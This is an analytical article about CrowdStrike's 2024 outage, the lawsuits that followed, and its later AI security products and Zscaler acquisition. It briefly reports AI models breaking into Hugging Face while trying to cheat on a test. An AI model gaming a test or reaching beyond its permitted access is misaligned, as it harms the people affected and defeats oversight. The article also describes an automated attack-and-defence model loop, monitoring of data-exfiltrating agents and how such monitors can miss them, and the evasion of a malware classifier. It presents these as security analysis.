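Later the same morning Kurtz said on NBC's *Today* programme that the company was "deeply sorry", according to Windows Central's *CrowdStrike's CEO finally apologizes after users react angrily to the firm's response*. He opened CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners* (2024), a letter published that day, with an apology and blamed a defect in a Falcon content update. The delay was therefore a matter of hours, and most of the public-relations experts Boyle consulted gave Kurtz's response a B overall. CrowdStrike's chief security officer, Shawn Henry, was blunter, writing in a post, "On Friday we failed you." Hetzner's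 *CrowdStrike CSO blasts own failure as stock plummets* (2024) compared the post favourably with Kurtz's first statement.

On 22 July the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Kurtz to testify in public. CrowdStrike replied that Adam Meyers was the appropriate witness, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2024), and Meyers testified on 24 September. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) describes his job as leading CrowdStrike's threat intelligence, which has little to do with how the company tests and releases its software. Kurtz or the head of engineering would have been a better witness.

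The technical response was more thorough. CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of its list, and added tests with a non-wildcard value in every field. It now tests every new description before release, and it hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike also began to release content in stages. A new file goes first to a small group of machines, then to larger groups, with a pause after each one to look for crashes. If CrowdStrike had sent file 291 to one sensor in a hundred and waited an hour, it would have crashed roughly 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The last group waits longest for protection against a new attack. Customers can now decide when and where content updates install. In July 2024, even a company that tried everything on a few machines first had no way to hold back file 291.

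Falcon's driver still runs in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike said it would move work out of the kernel as Windows allowed, but that Windows needed significant changes before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver.

### The lawsuits

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, far more than any other US airline. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024 and claimed more than $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the slow recovery on Delta's outdated systems and said that Delta had refused help. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to CrowdStrike, Kurtz personally contacted Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, and got no answer. Bastian said that CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice.

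In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's suit against CrowdStrike go ahead, including the claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The headline of Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* suggests the opposite, but the article counts as lost several claims that Delta had already withdrawn. The negligence claim matters most to how much Delta could recover, because CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta caps the damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the company to pay a few million dollars at most, Gizmodo reported.

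Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, according to the ruling quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike's own analysis largely supports this, since any Windows machine with the affected sensor would have crashed the next time Windows reported activity on a pipe. It is for the court to decide whether the omission amounts to gross negligence. The case was still proceeding in January 2026, according to Particle News.

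CrowdStrike has won the other main cases. Shareholders led by New York State's comptroller accused it of hiding poor testing from investors and alleged that it had "no test plans and no quality assurance team", according to Cyber Daily's *Judge dismisses investor lawsuit claiming CrowdStrike defrauded shareholders* (2026). Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit on 12 January 2026. The case ended when the shareholders chose not to file an amended complaint, according to *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc.*, a page about the case by the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check. Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Shareholders Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage* (2026) reports that another group of shareholders dropped a related suit against executives and directors in April. In May the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld CrowdStrike's win against a group of air passengers.

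Pitman ruled that the shareholders had not plausibly alleged false statements or an intent to defraud, according to Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026). He did not find that the testing had been good.

### Did Kurtz preside over the same failure twice?

On the day of the outage, the technology analyst Anshel Sag pointed out on X that CrowdStrike's chief executive had been McAfee's chief technology officer in April 2010. News sites soon turned this into an accusation, as in Varanasi's headline *This is the 2nd time CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz has been at the centre of a global tech failure*.

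Sag was right about Kurtz's jobs. Kurtz had been McAfee's chief technology officer for six months when McAfee released DAT 5958, and he was leading CrowdStrike, as he had since its founding, when CrowdStrike released file 291.

The two failures had different technical causes. McAfee's program worked as designed, but a bad signature made it remove a file that Windows needed. A list of protected system files would have prevented this, but it would not have helped CrowdStrike, whose program itself had a bug and crashed while reading its instructions. In both cases, however, the company sent out a content update after tests that could not have revealed the fault, and the update disabled machines in a way that made remote repair difficult or impossible.

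There is no good evidence that Kurtz was responsible for McAfee's releases. As chief technology officer he oversaw technology strategy, while Bryan Barney ran product operations. McPherson made the apologies, but the analyst Rothman (2010), in *Who DAT McAfee Fail?*, thought the chief executive, Dave DeWalt, should have made them. Neither CRN nor 404 Tech Support mentions Kurtz in its account of the failure.

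At CrowdStrike, Kurtz was chief executive and therefore answerable for how the company released its product. The shareholders went further and alleged that he and the company's president, Michael Sentonas, had built a culture that put speed first to maximise profits. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reported that their suit failed, and no public document shows that Kurtz himself chose to send content to every customer at once. But he had been a senior executive at McAfee when it was telling customers to try each update on a few machines first, and the company he then ran for 12 years did not do this with its own content updates until after the outage.

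## What AI means in CrowdStrike's products, and the turn to selling it

In November 2026, 28 months after CrowdStrike was apologising for the outage, Kurtz said that he saw a path for the company to become "the largest AI safety and security company the world has ever seen". CrowdStrike uses "AI" to mean four different things, and only one concerns the safety of AI that customers run themselves.

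### Four things under one label

The oldest form of AI in CrowdStrike's products is a set of machine-learning models that score files and behaviour. CrowdStrike trains a model on large numbers of files known to be harmful or harmless, until it can tell most of them apart by features such as how a file is packed and which Windows functions it uses. The model then gives each new file a score, and Falcon blocks files that score too high. Unlike a signature, the model can catch a file nobody has seen before. In August 2016 CrowdStrike put such a model on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file, and Falcon Prevent brought the method to customers' endpoints the next year. Other models score sequences of events, such as Word starting PowerShell.

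CrowdStrike introduced Charlotte AI, an assistant built on language models, in May 2023. Analysts can ask it in plain English which of their company's machines have a newly announced vulnerability, instead of writing a database query. Charlotte later began sorting some alerts into real attacks and false alarms. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that, with Nvidia's software, it did this twice as fast as at launch and with half the computing power, but those figures don't measure how accurately it sorts alerts.

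SafeMind, launched on 1 September 2026, pairs an attacking model, Red Tempest, with a defending one, Blue Solano. CrowdStrike built both on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. They work on a digital copy of a customer's systems, inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. In the version that Nvidia describes, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The attacking side breaks into the copy while Falcon sensors record what happens.
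2. The defending side compares the attack with the recording and works out which steps the existing detection rules missed.
3. It writes new rules and replays the recording against them. Rules that catch nothing go back for correction.
4. The attacking side tries again, knowing what the defence caught, until it can find no other way in.

This is close to what *Hacking Exposed* taught administrators to do by hand, which was to attack, fix and attack again. It should be much cheaper to repeat than a penetration test, but its results depend on how complete the copy is. If somebody has stored a payroll login on the lobby screen and the copy leaves it out, Red Tempest can't find that route.

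Most of SafeMind was also not yet for sale as a product. According to CrowdStrike's page on its AI lab, the first commercial use is a consulting service in which Red Tempest reviews customers' code for vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike plans to base later products on the two models.

Falcon Guardian protects customers from their own AI agents, programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. If a company lets an agent read its sales records to write a weekly report, and the agent starts copying them to an outside AI service, Guardian is meant to detect this on the computer where the agent runs and stop it. On 3 November 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) added an "AI Kill Switch" to the product. Guardian watches the behaviour of agents, much as Falcon watched the behaviour of intruders in 2013. It has the same weakness, since an agent that misuses data it is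 allowed to read may look much like one doing its job.

### New products or new words?

CrowdStrike already advertised Falcon's "cloud-scale AI" in its 2019 prospectus, but its main pitch was the cloud. It compared itself to the companies that had moved sales and personnel software there, and presented AI as one of the benefits of collecting so much data in one place. By its annual report for the year to January 2024, CrowdStrike was calling Falcon "AI-native". This was mostly a change of wording, since Falcon still consisted of a sensor and analysis in the cloud.

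Kurtz's quotes in the quarterly results changed faster. In November 2024 he led with the size of CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue and its status as a "pure play" security company (CrowdStrike, 2024). In the results published in December 2025, he called the company "the enabler of secure AI transformation" (CrowdStrike, 2025). By June 2026 it was "AI security infrastructure" (CrowdStrike, 2026), and in November Kurtz called Falcon "the security operating system for the agentic era" (24/7 Wall St.). But the standard description at the foot of the SafeMind launch release still called Falcon "cloud-native" and listed AI among several ingredients (CrowdStrike, 2026).

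CrowdStrike began marketing its products as AI before it added Guardian and SafeMind. Both are real additions, but the AI label now also covers a good deal of older software.

CrowdStrike wasn't early in selling AI, either. Kurtz's co-author McClure founded Cylance in 2012 to sell antivirus software that used a machine-learning model instead of signatures. Cylance's product was on the market about three years before Falcon Prevent. BlackBerry agreed to buy Cylance for $1.4 billion in 2018 and to sell it for $160 million and some shares in 2024. BlackBerry was surely responsible for part of that fall. But in 2019 researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber also showed that they could get malware past Cylance's file-scoring model by adding text from a video game to the end of the file, which didn't change what the malware did.

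CrowdStrike also cited AI when it announced on 7 May 2025 that it would cut about 500 jobs, 5 percent of its staff. Kurtz wrote to employees that AI "flattens our hiring curve" and helps the company turn ideas into products faster. He may well be right, but CrowdStrike was losing money that quarter and still paying for the outage, which would have been reason enough for the cuts. The company also sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in saying that AI saves labour.

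### Kurtz's case for arming the defenders

Kurtz made his case at Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's annual conference, on the day SafeMind launched. He built it around a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a test. *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports his argument that AI now gives every attacker a nation-state's capabilities and that defenders had no equal models. He argued that defenders therefore needed models built for them, which CrowdStrike was selling.

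**According to Kurtz, every attacker now has a state's capabilities.** He used to rank attackers in a pyramid, with activists at the bottom, criminals in the middle and states at the top, because only states had the patience and the money for talent and tools. Now, he said, "there are no tiers at all".

Attackers have gained a lot from AI. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Astra vs. CrowdStrike SafeMind*. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that a China-backed group had used an AI attack tool to compromise 140 sensitive targets in 11 days. But the group already had state backing, so the case shows a strong attacker getting faster rather than a weak one catching up. Kurtz's better example is a Chinese-made toolkit that he described on CNBC in December. The user enters the name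 of a company, and a fleet of agents tries to break into it. Kurtz said that 12,000 versions were in use, but he didn't say how often they succeed.

CrowdStrike's own chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, was more restrained. In CRN's *CrowdStrike Providing Massive ‘Benefit’ To Partners With Access To Frontier AI Models*, he called some of the new models "more incremental than revolutionary" and said they were particularly good at chaining known vulnerabilities together. Stronger models have come out since, so his remark is a poor guide to what attackers can do now. The more lasting objection is that states have advantages besides skill. A criminal with a good model still lacks spies, protection from arrest and the money to run thousands of agents for months, and states can use the same models. The gap between criminals and states is probably much smaller than it was, but it hasn't closed.

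The premise that defenders lack equal models is the weakest, because CrowdStrike's own announcements contradict it. In April 2026, about four months before the speech, the company launched Project QuiltWorks, a coalition that uses frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to help find and fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the models, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Project QuiltWorks coalition to tackle AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026). Security MEA's *CrowdStrike Selected for OpenAI’s Trusted Access for Cyber Program* reported that OpenAI also admitted CrowdStrike to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. CrowdStrike advertised its "premier access to frontier cyber models".

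Kurtz made a fair complaint that the guardrails that stop a general model from writing an attack can also stop it from helping a victim analyze one. OpenAI also restricted Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first, so a hospital with two security staff may have had to wait for them. But those limits hold back many attackers too, which weakens the claim that every attacker has a state's capabilities. It would be more accurate to say that defenders had uneven access.

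Even if defenders did lack access to general models, it would not follow that they need specialised ones, since AI companies could give more of them access. The case for specialised models has to rest on quality and cost. Cost is a serious argument because a defender has to check everything all the time, so a model that is nearly as good at a small fraction of the price could be the better choice.

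The most informative evidence on quality is a test that Nvidia and CrowdStrike ran together. Both companies sell the result, but they published the counts. Two systems, one using Nemotron models and the other a frontier model, wrote detection rules from a recorded attack. The companies then tried the rules that passed against eight new attacks of the same type. Five of the 11 Nemotron rules (45 percent) caught at least one attack, compared with 10 of the frontier system's 35 (29 percent). Three Nemotron rules and no frontier rules also passed a stricter quality review, and together those three caught all eight attacks.

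That is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If two fewer of the Nemotron rules had worked, their share would have been 27 percent, below the frontier system's. The frontier system also produced twice as many rules that caught something. Nvidia calls the test "a directional system-level case study, not a general benchmark". The test covered one type of attack and included too little ordinary traffic to show how many false alarms the rules would raise at a real company.

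The test also didn't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. In an earlier stage, 16.5 percent of rules caught the recorded attack with a basic Nemotron set-up, compared with 41.9 percent with a tuned one. The tuned set-up had both a better harness and an extra specialised model, so it is unclear how much each contributed. CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* (2026) argues that the harness is "the real differentiator". If so, defenders may need good harnesses more than new models. SafeMind's harnesses already work with other companies' models.

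### Fifty-two percent better than what?

Kurtz gave the boldest figures the day after the speech. He said "we were 52% better than the best frontier model" at identifying vulnerabilities and other issues "in our test", and 98 percent cheaper (Villamil, 2026, *AI control plane emerges as George Kurtz details SafeMind*). CrowdStrike and Nvidia published other figures at about the same time.

| Where the claim appeared | Claimed advantage | Claimed saving | Compared with |
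|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtz's interview with theCUBE | 52% better at finding vulnerabilities and other issues | 98% | "The best frontier model" |
| CrowdStrike's launch release | 29% higher detection rate, six times faster repair | 99% | Leading frontier models and open-source ones |
| Nvidia's account of CrowdStrike's internal tests | Blue Solano 13% more accurate | 97% | The leading proprietary frontier model tested |

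The figures don't necessarily conflict, because finding a vulnerability is a different task from detecting an attack. But none of the three accounts names the rival model or gives the number of test cases. They also omit whether the rival had an equally good harness, how many false findings each system produced, and which costs CrowdStrike counted.

"52% better" is also hard to interpret without the underlying scores. If the frontier model found 50 of 100 planted flaws, SafeMind would have found 76, a big improvement. If the frontier model found 10, SafeMind would have found about 15, and both would have missed most of them. CrowdStrike showed it can publish a proper test when it released a set of security benchmarks for AI with Meta in September 2025, but the SafeMind release does not mention them, and buyers have only the seller's numbers, as in the NSS Labs dispute.

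SiliconANGLE, which owns theCUBE, attached a disclosure notice to the interview. In its notices from earlier Fal.Con conferences, the site said that theCUBE was a paid media partner and that CrowdStrike sponsored the coverage but had no editorial control over it. The article is good evidence of what Kurtz said, but nobody in it tests his claims.

Kurtz also said on CNBC's *Mad Money* on 2 December that almost half of the cyberattacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). He did not say how many attacks there were or what counted as assistance. The figure could include both a criminal who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a fraudulent email and one who sends AI agents to break into a bank. CrowdStrike also can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, because a well-written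 email looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The true share could be higher or lower, and one month is too short to show a trend.

In the same interview, Kurtz said discovered vulnerabilities had risen fourfold in a year, from 4,000 to 17,000. He seems to have meant monthly totals, since an average of about 4,000 vulnerabilities were published each month in 2025. If so, 17,000 a month is more than 550 a day, compared with the 15 to 20 a day he cited when he was selling Foundstone. CrowdStrike's own count shows a much smaller rise. In the first half of 2026, the published total reached nearly two-thirds of the figure for all of 2025, a pace about a third faster. Most of a fourfold increase would therefore have had to come since June.

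Kurtz also exaggerated at Fal.Con when he declared "breakout time is over". Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. CrowdStrike's figure for the average had fallen from 62 minutes to 48 and then 29, and the fastest case it recorded in 2025 took 27 seconds. (CRN's version of the speech gives 27 minutes, evidently a slip.) These times are alarming, but an average of 29 minutes still leaves time to respond.

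### A record quarter, and how little of it was Guardian

On 23 November 2026 CrowdStrike reported revenue of $1.58 billion for the three months to October, up 28 percent from a year earlier. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) rose 27 percent to $6.26 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. CrowdStrike added $419 million of ARR in the quarter, up from $256 million and $333 million in the previous two quarters, and made a net profit of $24.9 million.

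Kurtz announced that Guardian had passed $100 million in ARR within its first year, though it did so only after the quarter ended. Even ignoring the timing, that is 1.6 percent of CrowdStrike's total ARR of $6.26 billion. The company's cloud security products bring in over $1 billion, about ten times as much as Guardian, according to CFi.CN's *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026). Total ARR grew by $1.34 billion over the year, of which Guardian can account for only about 7 percent.

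AI probably helped sales by more than this, because a customer who is frightened of AI attackers may buy ordinary endpoint protection. But Kurtz credited the growth to customers replacing other suppliers through Falcon Flex, a contract in which they commit to spending a set amount and then choose products. AI may prompt customers to contact CrowdStrike, but they still mostly buy Falcon's other products.

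### The agreement to buy Zscaler

The same morning, CrowdStrike announced a much bigger bet, an agreement to buy Zscaler, a network-security company in California, for about $43.9 billion in shares. Zscaler's service sits between a company's users and the applications they connect to. Under an approach known as zero trust, it checks whether each user or program may use a particular application, instead of trusting everything inside the office network. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, explains the combination: CrowdStrike monitors what happens on a device, and Zscaler controls what the device can reach.

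Zscaler's shareholders are to receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each Zscaler share they own. That was worth about $260 at the time, 34 percent more than Zscaler's last closing price. The shareholders would own 15.9 percent of the combined company. Zscaler's founder, Jay Chaudhry, would keep running the business and join CrowdStrike's board. Both boards have approved the deal, but regulators and Zscaler's shareholders have not yet done so. CrowdStrike expects to complete it between 1 August 2027 and 31 January 2028, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike’s ‘Watershed’ Zscaler Acquisition Deal*.

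"Why now? Because of AI," Chaudhry told analysts. Kurtz gave the example of an agent that takes sensitive data from a laptop and sends it to an unauthorised AI model. Falcon would detect the activity on the laptop, Zscaler would track where the data was going, and a single "kill switch" would stop both the agent and the connection. Zscaler's records would also help train SafeMind.

The example makes sense, but it doesn't quite explain why CrowdStrike had to buy Zscaler, since the two already had more than 2,000 shared customers and 16 integrations. Kurtz's answer was that a partnership only connects separate products, while one company can combine the data, the plans and the sales. The sales matter most here. About 8,000 Zscaler customers buy nothing from CrowdStrike, and the purchase would bring in nearly $4 billion of ARR, some forty times what Guardian brings in. CrowdStrike would have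 good reason to want that even if AI agents didn't exist.

Investors were doubtful at first. CrowdStrike's shares fell more than 8 percent before trading opened that day, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike to acquire Zscaler in $44B deal* (2026). Because the price is in shares, the fall cut the premium for Zscaler's owners from 34 percent to about 23 percent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) listed the risks as dilution of existing shareholders, regulatory review and the difficulty of merging the companies. By 3 December, CrowdStrike's shares had risen to $256, above their price before the announcement, which made the offer worth about $290 per Zscaler share.

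The deal would also put CrowdStrike in more direct competition with Palo Alto Networks, which already sells both kinds of protection. Customers may worry more about depending on one supplier. A bad CrowdStrike file stopped their computers in July 2024, and a company that bought everything from the combined firm would rely on it for both its computers and the connections between them. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, told Otto that the company was not asking anyone to use it as their only supplier, but he also said, "We want to be the operating system of security."
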